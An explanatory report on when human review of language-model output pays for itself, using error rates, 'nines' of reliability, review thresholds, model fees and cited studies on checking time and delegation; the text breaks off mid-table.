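# From 98 to 99.9 Percent Accuracy: Error Rates, Human Review and the Cost of Using Language Models

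## Accuracy, error rates and human review: the terms and the argument

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to write responses to requests. Firms use these models to read invoices, answer customers, summarise records and write software. Every model makes mistakes, so firms have to decide how much of the output a person should check before anyone acts on it.

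One argument about that decision compares a model that is 98 percent accurate with one that is 99.9 percent accurate. The second makes one error for every twenty the first makes, which might be few enough for the firm to stop checking every output. If most of the money goes on checking, the better model could cost less overall even at several times the price. The argument can go wrong in several places, which are easier to find with fixed terms and one example.

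### Ten thousand documents

Suppose a firm uses a model to extract the supplier's name, the date and the amount due from 10,000 documents. Each document is an item, meaning one unit of output that somebody can accept or reject. A document is wrong if any field in it is wrong. The error rate, q, is the share of items the model gets wrong, or 1 minus its accuracy. At 98 percent accuracy, q is 0.02 and 200 documents are wrong. At 99 percent, 100 are wrong, and at 99.9 percent, 10 are wrong.

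Suppose a reviewer reads every document and catches every error. On average the reviewer reads 1/q documents for each error found, which is 50 at 98 percent accuracy and 1,000 at 99.9 percent. At two minutes a document, the reviewer finds an error every hour and 40 minutes at 98 percent and about every 33 hours at 99.9 percent. Reading everything takes 333 hours either way, but the reviewer corrects 200 errors with the weaker model and 10 with the stronger.

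| Accuracy | Error rate (q) | Nines | Wrong documents in 10,000 | Documents read per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 98% | 2% | 1.7 | 200 | 50 |
| 99% | 1% | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 4 | 1 | 10,000 |

Accuracy percentages make it hard to see how much the error rate changes. Going from 98 to 99.9 percent removes 95 percent of errors, while the larger gain in percentage points from 90 to 95 percent only halves them. Engineers therefore count nines. 99 percent is two nines, 99.9 percent is three, and each further nine means a tenth as many errors. The number of nines is −log₁₀(q), where q is the error rate, so 98 percent is 1.7 nines, and the twentyfold reduction in errors from 98 to 99.9 percent adds 1.3 nines.

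A model's measured accuracy depends on what counts as an item. If each document has twenty fields and the model gets 99.9 percent of fields right, it gets every field right in only about 98 percent of documents, assuming the errors are independent. A vendor could honestly quote either figure as the model's accuracy.

### Checking, and what it costs

A system has a human in the loop when a person must check or approve outputs before they take effect. Aalto University's course page *Security, Limits, and Responsible Use* describes an assistant that drafts tickets for support staff. The program shows the draft to an operator, who must confirm it before the ticket is created. According to the page, this oversight is weaker than it looks if the operator can easily bypass the step. The page also notes that people need not approve every low-risk output, though this is a point about good design,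 not the law.

Under full review, a person checks every document, while under selective review they check only those flagged as likely to be wrong or as costly if wrong, such as invoices above a certain sum. An audit checks a sample to estimate the error rate and leaves most individual errors uncorrected.

Reviewers also miss errors. The detection rate, s, is the share of wrong items that a reviewer catches, and an escaped error is a wrong item that the firm uses because nobody caught it. If s is 0.8, a figure chosen only for illustration, full review of the 98 percent model's output catches 160 of the 200 errors and lets 40 escape. That is four times the 10 errors that the 99.9 percent model makes without any review.

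The remaining quantities are sums of money.

| Symbol | Term | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Review cost | The cost of having a person check one document |
| r | Repair cost | The cost of correcting an error that review has caught |
| c | Cost of an escaped error | The average loss when the firm uses a wrong document, for instance by paying the wrong amount |

Together they give the review threshold, the error rate below which checking an item costs more than it saves (v / (s(c − r)) in the simplest model). A firm can also misjudge which side of the threshold it is on. Over-trust means believing that a model errs less often than it does, and so checking too little. If a firm believes its model is 99.9 percent accurate when it is only 98 percent accurate, it expects 10 errors in 10,000 items and gets 200.

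### From uptime to self-driving cars

Refiners grade the purity of metals by nines, and computer engineers have long measured uptime the same way. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the company's book on keeping large online services running, describes the practice. A service with a target of 99.99 percent may be down for 52.56 minutes a year. Because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always up, Google usually counts requests instead of minutes. At the same target, a system that handles 2.5 million requests a day may fail 250 of them. The chapter extends the method to batch jobs by counting the records processed correctly, and the same arithmetic applies to the 10,000 documents.

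A failed request usually produces an error message or a timeout, so software can count the failures. But an invoice total that a language model has misread looks just like one it has read correctly, which is why human reviewers are needed.

The chapter also argues that a firm can spend too much on reliability. Google aims to make a service reliable enough and no more, and it sets the target according to the stakes. Its office products for businesses might have a target of 99.9 percent, while YouTube got a lower one when Google bought it because new features mattered more at the time. The kind of failure matters as well as the number of failures. A contacts application that sometimes fails to show a profile picture is a nuisance, but one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger may be worth shutting down until engineers have fixed it.

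The phrase "march of nines" entered the debate about AI largely through Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he recalled a faultless ride in an early Waymo car around 2014. The ride made the problem seem nearly solved, but a decade of work followed. Karpathy explained that a demonstration that works 90 percent of the time is only the first nine, and "every single nine is the same amount of work." He said Tesla got through two or three nines in five years. He argued that the gap between demonstration and product is widest where failure has serious consequences, which he thought was true of production software but not of casual programming with AI.

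As self-driving cars become more reliable, fewer people are needed to watch them. *The March of Nines*, an essay on technology writer Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, describes how this could happen. At 90 percent reliability, a minder sits in each car. At 99 percent the minder moves to a remote centre but still watches one car, at 99.9 percent one minder can watch six, and after several more nines a few people can look after tens of thousands. The essay gives no source for these ratios, so they are better read as an illustration than as data. The document firm hopes for a similar pattern, with the same labour spread over more and more items.

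Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Stripe co-founder John Collison in March 2026 that an off-the-shelf model that handles images and text, with some further training, will drive quite well in ordinary conditions but remains orders of magnitude short of what a driverless car requires. Waymo was then giving about half a million driverless rides a week. Dolgov said such a model might be enough for a driver-assistance product, where a person stays responsible and "the number of nines is drastically lower." He called the step from assistance to full autonomy a qualitative jump, because the hardest parts of the two problems differ. If the same is true outside driving, a model that works well with human review may need more than a lower error rate to work without it, such as a way to recognise documents it cannot read.

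### What a nine costs

People who have built reliable systems disagree about how much each additional nine of reliability costs. Karpathy holds that the cost is constant. Kelly's essay reports that view as workplace folklore, alongside a harsher one that each nine takes ten times as much time and money as the one before. Dolgov seems to hold the harsher view, according to Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, a machine-made summary of a 2026 talk and so a weak source for exact wording. According to the Google chapter, an improvement in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the previous one.

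The disagreement greatly changes the estimated effort of going from 98 to 99.9 percent accuracy. If every nine takes the same effort, this step takes about three quarters of the effort needed to reach 98 percent. If each nine takes ten times the effort of the last, and effort grows smoothly in between, the step takes about nineteen times the effort needed to reach 98 percent. If each nine takes a hundred times the effort of the last, it takes about 400 times.

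Both camps agree on why the effort does not decrease. Kelly argues that doing more of the same does not produce the next nine. A firm that wants 99.99 percent uptime instead of 99.9, for example, needs new layers of redundancy, new monitoring and often a new way of organising the work. Failures also become scarcer as a system improves, so engineers have fewer to learn from. Ten thousand documents contain 200 errors at 98 percent accuracy and only 10 at 99.9.

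There is little evidence to settle the dispute, and some of it fits either side. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Driverless Cars and the '90-90 Rule'* reports that Sacha Arnoud, then a director of engineering at Waymo, told a class at MIT that the first 90 percent of the technology took 10 percent of the time and that the last 10 percent was taking ten times the initial effort. This would support the tenfold view if the last 10 percent were a single nine, but it contains many. Kelly puts human drivers at about one injury crash per million miles, which is six nines if each mile counts as one item. Ten times the initial effort, spread over the five nines after the first, averages twice the effort of the first nine for each. That is more effort per nine than under Karpathy's rule and far less than under the tenfold view.

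It is also unclear how far experience with self-driving cars applies to language models. Patel objected in the interview that self-driving teams spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which newer models have from the start, and that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy readily agreed with the second point but only partly with the first, because language models still have many gaps. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, to the effect that better AI does not remove the later work, though Waymo has a long head start and would benefit if there were no shortcut.

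The developer of the system bears all these costs. A firm that rents a language model pays per use, and the developer can spread the cost of a nine over all its customers, so even a very expensive nine doesn't have to make each document expensive to process.

Google's chapter gives an example of how to decide whether another nine is worth its cost. A service earns $1 million, every request is worth the same, and the engineers could raise availability from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. The improvement would add 0.09 percent of revenue, or $900, so it is worth making if it costs less than that. The same reasoning shows quickly diminishing returns for the documents. Going from 90 to 99 percent removes 900 errors in 10,000, the next nine removes 90, and the one after that removes 9. Even if Karpathy is right that each nine costs the same, the cost of avoiding one error rises tenfold with each nine.

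By that reasoning, few firms would pay for 99.9 percent accuracy unless their errors were very costly. The argument about 98 and 99.9 percent adds a second source of value, the reviewers' time. Full review takes the same number of hours at any accuracy, so a modest improvement in the model saves almost none of them. The firm saves those hours all at once, when the error rate drops below the review threshold and it can stop full review.

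### The argument in six premises

A guest post on VentureBeat by the engineer Nikhil Mungel applies the march of nines to business software. It recommends sending risky steps to a stronger model or a person and letting the rest through. The commentator Alpesh Nakrani argues that firms should watch the cost of each good output they accept, including the model's charges, review, rework, damage from accepted errors and monitoring. In Nakrani's invented example, accepted errors cost $424,200 a week, and the model's charges are negligible by comparison.

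1. Going from 98 to 99.9 percent accuracy cuts errors twentyfold. The arithmetic is safe, but the premise is false of a real firm if the two figures come from different kinds of document or different definitions of a mistake, or do not hold on the firm's own files.

2. The stakes of a task fix a review threshold. This would be false if nobody could put even a rough cost on an escaped error, or if that cost varied so much from item to item that no single threshold made sense.

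3. For many tasks the threshold lies between 2 and 0.1 percent. It might turn out that most tasks tolerate a 2 percent error rate already, or that most still need full review at 0.1 percent, and in either case the improvement would change little.

4. Crossing the threshold lets the deployer (the firm that puts the model to use) stop checking every item and turn to selective review or audits. A law or contract that demands a person's approval would defeat this, as would a firm's inability to tell that it had crossed. So would a mere change of place for the labour: Karpathy suspected that driverless cars had not removed the person but moved them out of sight, while admitting to no knowledge of Waymo's arrangements.

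5. Review labour costs more than the model. The reverse holds where a person can check an output at a glance, or where the model does so much computing on each item that its charges exceed a reviewer's wages.

6. So a dearer, more reliable model can be cheaper overall. Even with the other five in place this fails if the extra price per item exceeds what the firm saves on review and errors, or if the cheaper model with selective review does the same job for less.

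## The error rate at which checking every output stops paying

### A check of fixed length

Take one of the 10,000 documents and suppose that checking it always takes the same time. If the firm uses the document unchecked, it loses c whenever the document is wrong, so its expected cost is qc. If a reviewer checks the document, the firm pays v whether or not there is anything to find. With probability q there is an error. The reviewer catches it with probability s, which costs the firm r for the repair, and otherwise the firm loses c after all. The expected cost with review is

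v + q(sr + (1 − s)c)

Review is worth its price when this sum is smaller than qc, which rearranges to

q > v / (s(c − r))

The right-hand side is the review threshold. A reviewer catches a share s of the errors, and each one caught saves the firm c − r, the loss avoided minus the cost of the repair. Checking a document pays if the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by s(c − r), exceeds the price of the check.

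Suppose a reviewer costs $1 a minute, so a two-minute check costs $2. A repair costs $5, an escaped error costs $205, and the reviewer catches every error. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The threshold is 2 / (1 × 200), or 1 percent. The firm's expected costs per document, excluding the model's charges, are as follows.

| Accuracy | With review | Without review | Cheaper choice | Cost for 10,000 documents |
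|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2.50 | $20.50 | Review | $25,000 |
| 98% | $2.10 | $4.10 | Review | $21,000 |
| 99% | $2.05 | $2.05 | Tie | $20,500 |
| 99.9% | $2.005 | $0.205 | No review | $2,050 |

Raising accuracy from 90 to 98 percent prevents 800 errors per 10,000 documents and saves 40 cents a document, while raising it from 98 to 99.9 percent prevents only 190 errors but saves $1.90 a document. Under full review, each error the model avoids saves only a $5 repair. Without review, each avoided error saves $205, and the firm no longer pays $2 to review each document.

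At exactly 99 percent accuracy, the firm could stop reviewing and save all the review hours at once, but it would save no money, because the 100 undetected errors would cost as much as the review did. At 99.1 percent, it would save 20 cents a document. Accuracy has to rise well above 99 percent, for example to 99.9 percent, before the firm saves much money.

The better model is worth more when reviewers miss errors. If a reviewer catches 80 percent of errors (s = 0.8), as in the earlier example, the threshold rises to 1.25 percent. The 98 percent model's error rate of 2 percent is still above that, so its output still needs review. With review, that model costs $2.90 a document, including 82 cents for the 40 errors the reviewer misses. Switching to the 99.9 percent model and dropping review saves $2.70 a document, compared with $1.90 if the reviewer caught every error.

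### How the stakes move the threshold

The two models can be worth almost the same to a firm with different stakes. Suppose an escaped error costs $5,005, perhaps because the payments are large and hard to recover. The threshold falls to 0.04 percent, which is below both models' error rates, so every output needs review. The firm pays $2.10 a document with the 98 percent model and $2.005 with the 99.9 percent model, a saving of 9.5 cents. If an escaped error costs only $25, the threshold is 10 percent and neither model's outputs need review. Errors then cost 50 cents a document at 98 percent accuracy and 2.5 cents at 99.9 percent, a saving of 47.5 cents.

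| Cost of an escaped error | Review threshold | 98% model | 99.9% model | Saving per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 10% | $0.50, no review | $0.025, no review | $0.475 |
| $205 | 1% | $2.10, review | $0.205, no review | $1.895 |
| $5,005 | 0.04% | $2.10, review | $2.005, review | $0.095 |

The more accurate model reduces reviewers' hours only in the middle case, where the threshold lies between the two error rates. With these review and repair costs, that happens when an escaped error costs between $105 and $2,005. The saving per document is just under $2 at the bottom of that range, where it is greatest, and 9.5 cents at the top. Below the range, the saving shrinks gradually. A firm that loses $60 per error would review neither model's output and would still save $1.14 a document by using the more accurate model.

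The size of the saving depends heavily on c, which is usually the figure a firm knows least about. Doubling c − r halves the threshold. A firm that estimates c at $205 when it is really $405 will stop reviewing once its error rate falls to 1 percent, but it should continue until the rate falls to 0.5 percent.

An average can also hide the few documents whose errors are expensive. Suppose 99 documents in 100 would cost $105 if wrong and the hundredth would cost $10,105. The average is still $205, but the threshold is 2 percent for the ordinary documents and about 0.02 percent for the expensive one, so a single rule for all the documents is wrong for one of the two groups. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) likewise concludes that no single cutoff suits fields within a document that differ in the consequences of an error, the price of a check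 and the skill of the reviewer.

That paper derives its rule independently, but it assumes that reviewed fields keep a fixed error rate, however good the model was, and it includes no separate repair cost. In the symbols used here, review pays when q exceeds v/c plus that residual rate. If reviewers in the example left 0.5 percent of documents wrong, the threshold would be about 1.5 percent. The residual rate matters most for very accurate models, because a reviewer who leaves 0.5 percent wrong, partly by introducing mistakes, would make the output of a 99.9 percent accurate model worse.

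The error rate at which checking every output stops paying depends as much on the cost of a check as on the cost of an error. The consultant Cook, in *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, sorts tasks by these two costs. A generated picture can be checked at a glance and seldom does harm. For code, both costs can vary widely. An experienced programmer may quickly spot a fault in the kind of code they could have written, but a novice building a safety-critical system cannot. When both costs are high, Cook advises reducing one of them. The choice affects how long review keeps paying as accuracy improves, because a cheaper check lowers the threshold, while a smaller loss per error raises it and lets the firm stop reviewing at a higher error rate.

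The cost of a check, v, also rises above $2 when reviewers are busy. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a person who must check AI drafts while other work waits, so each minute of checking delays the rest of the queue. The threshold rises with the cost of that delay. If delay added $2 to the cost of every check in the example, v would be $4, the threshold would be 2 percent, and the firm would gain nothing by reviewing even the 98 percent model. A busy team may therefore be acting sensibly when it skips more checks, even though more errors get through.

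The other quantity in the rule, q, has to be measured on the task itself. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI in regulated firms, reports an extreme case. One model with openly available weights scored 92.7 percent across all the workflows tested but 31.9 percent on reconciliation, which meant deciding whether a statement's figures agreed and, if not, by how much they differed. On that task a mid-tier commercial model scored 98.6 percent and a frontier model 97.2. The paper argues that firms should care less about accuracy than about the share of output a person must still inspect. By that measure the two commercial models would be equal at the example's costs, because both err more than 1 percent of the time and all their output would need checking. The mid-tier model makes half as many errors, which would save about 7 cents an item in repairs.

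### When the reviewer can look for longer

A two-minute check suits a short invoice, but a reviewer can spend anywhere from a minute to a day on a contract or a computer program, and it makes sense to spend longer when the model is less reliable. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how much longer, using a theory of search that B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s.

Let V be the minutes spent checking one item. (The capital distinguishes it from v, which is a sum of money.) If there is an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

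s = 1 − exp(−V/k)

where k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If k is two minutes, a reviewer finds 63 percent of errors in two minutes, 86 percent in four and 95 percent in six. Each extra minute finds less than the one before.

The reviewer should stop when another minute costs as much as it is expected to save. After V minutes, the chance that the item contains an error the reviewer has not found is q exp(−V/k). The reviewer would find such an error at a rate of 1/k per minute and save c − r each time. With a minute costing $1, the best stopping point satisfies

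q exp(−V/k) × (c − r)/k = 1

and the solution is

V = k ln(q/q*), where q* = k/(c − r)

The review threshold is again q*. If q is below it, even the first minute of review costs more than it saves, so the best V is zero. With k at two minutes and the other costs as before, q* is 2/200, or 1 percent, the same as for the fixed check.

| Accuracy | Best checking time per document | Errors made in 10,000 | Errors that escape | Expected cost per document |
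|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.6 minutes | 1,000 | 100 | $7.11 |
| 98% | 1.4 minutes | 200 | 100 | $3.49 |
| 99% | None | 100 | 100 | $2.05 |
| 99.9% | None | 10 | 10 | $0.205 |

The same number of errors remain after review whether the model is 90, 98 or 99 percent accurate. The reviewer keeps checking until the remaining risk of error is too low to justify another minute, and that threshold depends only on the costs. Reaching it takes longer with a worse model. While a model's error rate is above the threshold, improving the model therefore speeds up the work but doesn't make the results more accurate. Results improve only when the model's own error rate falls below the threshold.

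A firm that wants to reduce escaped errors sooner can make errors easier to find, for instance by showing the relevant part of the invoice beside each extracted field. Halving k to one minute would halve the threshold and let 50 errors through instead of 100. Lijo predicts that such aids, including sources and tests, reduce both errors and total time, but has not tested this.

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold fall in the error rate cuts checking time by the same amount, 2.3 times k, as long as the error rate stays above the threshold. The case with $5,005 at stake shows this best because its threshold is only 0.04 percent. The reviewer should spend 11.0 minutes on each document at 90 percent accuracy, 6.4 at 99 percent and 1.8 at 99.9 percent. Each step saves 4.6 minutes, although the first raises accuracy by nine percentage points and the second by only 0.9.

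In that case, going from 98 to 99.9 percent accuracy saves six minutes a document, or about 1,000 hours over 10,000 documents, and lowers the total expected cost by $6.09. The same improvement at the same stakes was worth 9.5 cents with the fixed check. The levels of the two sets of costs can't be compared directly, because the fixed two-minute check caught every error and this reviewer would catch 63 percent of them in that time. With a fixed check, almost all of the saving comes from crossing the threshold, while a reviewer who can adjust the time spent saves something with each reduction in the error rate.

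This supports the argument about 98 and 99.9 percent, since a better model can pay for itself even in high-stakes work that will need review for years. But reviewing also becomes harder, because the reviewer must know the error rate and shorten each check by the right amount. A reviewer who trusts the model too much will save time but miss more errors.

### Which tasks have a cliff

In deriving the formulas, Lijo assumes that an item contains at most one error that matters and that repairing it leaves nothing else wrong. Lijo also assumes that the reviewer knows q, weighs the firm's full loss from an escaped error, and decides in advance how long to look, and that the chance of finding an error follows the exponential curve above.

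Some of these assumptions can be dropped with little effect. If the reviewer stops at the first error found, the share of items that escape with an error is no longer quite constant and rises slightly as the model improves. In Lijo's own example, where the threshold is 0.85 percent, that share is 0.60 percent when the model errs 30 percent of the time and 0.84 percent when it errs 2 percent of the time. Changing the detection curve has a larger effect. Lijo tried two other curves, and with both the logarithmic rule no longer held and the escape rate varied with the quality of the model. With any detection curve, though, a reviewer who expects fewer errors checks no more than before and usually less.

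The search also has to be open-ended, and many searches are not. A reviewer who has compared all three fields of an invoice with the original has nothing left to check. The search in Lijo's experiment was limited in the same way. An AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short briefs containing nine figures from company filings. Each brief was either correct or had one wrong figure planted in it. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time, so nine lookups covered everything. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worth doing when the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5 percent.

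Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate and counted its lookups in 120 reviews. In 96 percent of them, the reviewer checked either none of the nine lines or all of them. At an error rate of 2 percent, it checked nothing in three quarters of the reviews. At 5 percent, just above break-even, it checked every line in 54 percent of them, and at 10 percent and above it always did. The average number of lookups rose with the logarithm of the error rate, as the model of graded checking predicts, even though the reviewer rarely checked only some of the lines.

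A partial check with one lookup caught 32 percent of the planted errors, and three lookups caught 48 percent. The reviewer mostly ignored partial checks, and Lijo estimates that this lost it under a minute per draft at a 2 percent error rate and about four minutes at 5 percent. The experiment used one AI reviewer whose instructions stated its costs, so it is weak evidence about people. It could not test the constant escape rate, because a full check always caught the error.

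Still, it suggests a way to sort tasks. Invoices, identity documents and short forms resemble the fixed check. They have few places where an error can be, and the reviewer either compares them with the source or doesn't. For these tasks, most of the savings come all at once when the error rate reaches the threshold, so a model that stops just short of it saves little. Long reports, legal briefs and large code changes resemble the graded check, because the reviewer can always open another source or try another case. A form with a hundred fields falls somewhere in between, since a firm can stop checking fields one at a time.

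### The floor under full review

When a person checks every item, the time spent checking limits how much time a model can save. Suppose a task takes H minutes by hand. With a model, a person spends P minutes explaining the task, L minutes waiting for the output and V minutes checking it, plus any time for repairs. Even if nothing needs repair, the work can be at most H/(P + L + V) times faster. Lijo compares this to Amdahl's law in computing, where the part of a program that can't be sped up limits how fast the whole program can run.

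*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on real tasks from 44 occupations, provides the best-known figures for knowledge work. On 220 tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work themselves and 109 minutes to judge a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, and graders preferred its work to the expert's 39 percent of the time.

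Patwardhan and colleagues then calculated how long a task takes if an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the whole task when it falls short. Adding 4.5 minutes for the model, 109 for review and 0.61 × 404 for redoing failed tasks gives 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times faster than working alone. If the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the work goes 1.39 times faster. With GPT-4o, a weaker model that won 12.5 percent of comparisons, the one-attempt method took longer than doing the work by hand. Given these review and task times, a model has to produce acceptable work on about 28 percent of tasks before it saves any time.

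The assumption that a failed draft needs a complete redo is pessimistic, and Lijo replaces it with a range. If failed drafts take no time to fix, only the 4.5 and 109 minutes remain, and the speedup is 404/113.5, or 3.56, however good GPT-5 is. If 109 minutes is a fair estimate of review time, the true speedup for GPT-5 in this workflow is between 1.12 and 3.56.

These results are from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. A 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* reports that the best model at the time matched or beat experts on about 74 percent of tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives rates of 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Putting the newer rates into the one-attempt formula, with the old review and model times, gives a rough idea of the effect of this improvement.

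| Share of drafts the expert accepts | Speedup with full review |
|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5, wins only) | 1.12 |
| 74% (best model in the 2026 poster, wins and ties) | 1.85 |
| 84.9% (GPT-5.5, wins and ties) | 2.3 |
| 100% (a perfect model) | 3.56 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the GPT-5 figure excludes ties, and nobody has published review times for the newer models. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* ranks Claude Opus 5.5, a more recent model, first on its own version of the test, but its scores compare models with one another and do not show how often experts would accept the work.

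Better models have made review-and-redo more worthwhile. But even if the model's work were perfect, the tasks would still take more than a quarter of the original time, almost all of it spent on review. Without the review, the same formula gives a speedup of 90. Lijo quotes OpenAI's announcement that models could do the tasks about 100 times faster, but that figure includes only the model's time.

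Review time may also fall with practice. Patwardhan and colleagues measured graders seeing a task for the first time and expected professionals to get quicker. But they also assumed that the expert catches every bad draft, and they left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Graders judged about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing entries catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, which is at most 2 percent of all its entries. With a review costing $86 on average, catching those mistakes would be enough to justify reviewing every entry only if each mistake would cost more than about $4,300. A wrong diagnosis could easily cost that much, but a poor slide deck probably wouldn't.

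Checking forms also takes a minimum amount of time, even when the software is right. Evdokimov, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Cost-Quality Gap in Document VLMs*, timed 50 trained annotators on several million fields over three months at a company that processes hundreds of millions of documents a year. Confirming a correct value took 0.3 times as long as finding and typing it by hand. Correcting a wrong one took 1.1 times as long, since the annotator had to notice the error and then find and type the right value anyway.

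If a share p of the suggestions is right, checking and correcting a field takes 0.3p + 1.1(1 − p) of the manual time. Suggestions save time as long as more than one in eight is right, so even a poor model helps. The work takes 0.38 of the manual time at 90 percent accuracy, 0.316 at 98 percent and 0.301 at 99.9 percent. For a firm that confirms every field, going from 98 to 99.9 percent therefore reduces the remaining labour by about 5 percent, and even perfect suggestions would make the work only about 3.3 times faster than doing it manually.

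Confirmation times were also similar across annotators, ranging from 0.27 to 0.34 of manual time, which supports treating this kind of check as having a fixed length.

The company accepts a field without review if the model gets that field right at least 95 percent of the time on test documents. Evdokimov and colleagues describe this threshold as a business decision. If it were also the break-even point and reviewers caught every error, an escaped error would cost about 6.8 times as much as entering the field by hand. At that cost, the 98 percent model would already need no review. The company reports savings of 82 and 86 percent on two groups of workflows. Confirming every field could never save more than 70 percent, so a good part of the benefit must come from fields that nobody reviews.

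### From a little checking to none

Part of the cost of human review is fixed, however few items need checking. A firm needs an available reviewer who understands the task, a queue, a way to correct records and a plan for when the reviewer is ill. Once it has paid for these, it can handle additional failures more cheaply by building better tools or handing the work to other people. Eliminating the last of the manual work can therefore save more than its share of the hours suggests, because the fixed costs also disappear.

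Suppose these fixed costs come to $5,000 for each batch of 10,000 documents. Full review then costs $25,000, and the error rate above which it is worth its cost rises from 1 to 1.25 percent. If the firm reviews only 500 documents, it saves $19,000, or $2 for each document it no longer checks. Dropping the last 500 saves another $6,000, or $12 each, because the fixed costs end too. Few firms will save that full $6,000, because they have to keep checking some documents to know whether the error rate has changed.

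*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) divides human effort into explaining a task, splitting it up, checking the results and correcting them, and assumes that each grows in proportion to the size of the task. Doubling the task therefore doubles the human effort, however good the model is, unless all four fall to zero. In simulations with the same share of unfamiliar decisions, a more capable AI system reduced human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, but total effort still grew linearly with task size.

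The straight line follows directly from the assumptions, as Liang acknowledges, and it is less discouraging than it sounds, because a firm that spends only a cent of labour on each document also has costs proportional to the number of documents. Liang's result rules out effort growing more slowly than the work, but it still allows gradual improvement through a fall in the effort each item needs. The result could also fail if one instruction settles many later decisions, if software can check the outputs, or if a system learns during the task. Liang calls the absence of a middle ground the prediction most likely to be wrong.

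### When the reviewer does not bear the loss

The calculation so far includes the firm's whole loss, but the employee who decides whether to check may bear little of it. If an escaped error costs the firm $205 but causes the reviewer only $25 worth of trouble, the reviewer's threshold for checking is an error rate of 10 percent, while the firm's is 1 percent. The reviewer would willingly accept the 98 percent model's output without checking it, even knowing that 2 percent of outputs are wrong.

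In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) study a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system and check the result, or give it to the system and not check. Workers differ in how well they find AI errors and in how much effort the task takes them by hand, and each picks the option that is best for them personally. They show that small differences in ability can then produce abrupt changes in behaviour, because a worker who gains anything by delegating a task gains most by delegating it every time.

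A better AI system can make the firm's results worse. In the paper's numerical example, a worker succeeds at 75 percent of tasks and the AI system at 65 percent. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the firm. A worker who is very bad at finding errors loses 14 × 0.10, or 1.4 units, by delegating a task, but saves the effort of doing it. If that effort is worth 1 unit, the worker keeps doing the task by hand. If the AI system improves to 70 percent, delegating loses only 0.7 units, so the worker hands over every task and checks nothing. The success rate then drops from 75 to 70 percent, and the firm loses 1.3 units a task but recovers 0.3 from the worker's reduced effort.

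The result is the opposite for people who are good at finding errors, since they can delegate and still catch most of them. The pattern held when Huang and colleagues changed several assumptions, for example by varying the difficulty of tasks and allowing repairs that don't require starting again. The switch was less abrupt when they assumed that each additional piece of work handed over burdens the worker more than the last, because some workers then delegate only part of the task. Rewarding visible checking led more workers to both delegate and check, and a tight time limit led workers to check less.

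The evidence from real work is thin. Huang and colleagues applied the model to records of radiologists reading chest X-rays with and without AI. Their worked example is one clinician, who got all 14 findings right on 44.7 percent of 38 cases alone and on 39.5 percent with the AI system's help, while spending about a third less time per case. The system alone got all 14 right on 36.8 percent. The model predicts that someone who checks poorly will be faster and less accurate with AI, but the drop in accuracy here is only two cases out of 38. Huang and colleagues intend the example to show how to estimate the model's quantities from data, not to test its causal claims.

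## Model price against the cost of review and errors

The costs so far leave out the model's fee. Let f be the fee for processing one item, and suppose it is 2 cents a document for the 98 percent model and 20 cents for the 99.9 percent model. For 10,000 documents, the bills are $200 and $2,000. The firm pays the fee whether or not anyone checks the output, so the fee doesn't change the review threshold and matters only when the firm chooses between models.

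### The critical price of an error

Without review, a document costs f + qc on average. If the cheaper model has fee f₁ and error rate q₁, and the dearer one has f₂ and q₂, the dearer model costs less overall when

c > (f₂ − f₁) / (q₁ − q₂)

The right-hand side is the critical price of error. In the example, the firm pays an extra $1,800 to avoid 190 errors, or $9.47 per avoided error (0.18/0.019). The purchase makes sense if an error costs the firm more than that.

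The result depends as much on the gap in error rates as on the gap in fees. If the more expensive model were 30 percentage points more accurate, the same 18-cent difference in fees would come to 60 cents per error avoided. If it raised accuracy from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, each error avoided would cost $200.

### The fee at three levels of stakes

The three cases from the previous section have the following results when review is an option. As before, a check costs $2, a repair costs $5 and the reviewer catches every error.

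| Cost of an escaped error | 98% model | 99.9% model | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $0.52, no review | $0.225, no review | 99.9%, by $0.295 |
| $205 | $2.12, review | $0.405, no review | 99.9%, by $1.715 |
| $5,005 | $2.12, review | $2.205, review | 98%, by $0.085 |

With these figures, the more expensive model is the better buy when an escaped error costs between $9.47 and $1,920. In the middle case, it would still be the better buy at $1.91 a document, about 96 times the cheaper model's fee. Above $1,920, as in the highest-stakes case, the firm does better to buy the cheaper model and check every document. With a perfect reviewer, each error then costs only a $5 repair, which is less than the $9.47 needed to justify paying 18 cents more per document.

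That last result depends on the reviewer catching every error. Under full review, an error costs the firm sr + (1 − s)c on average, which is the amount to compare with $9.47. Because each escaped error costs $5,005, even a few misses change the result.

| Detection rate (s) | Average cost of an error under full review | Saving per document from the 99.9% model |
|---|---|---|
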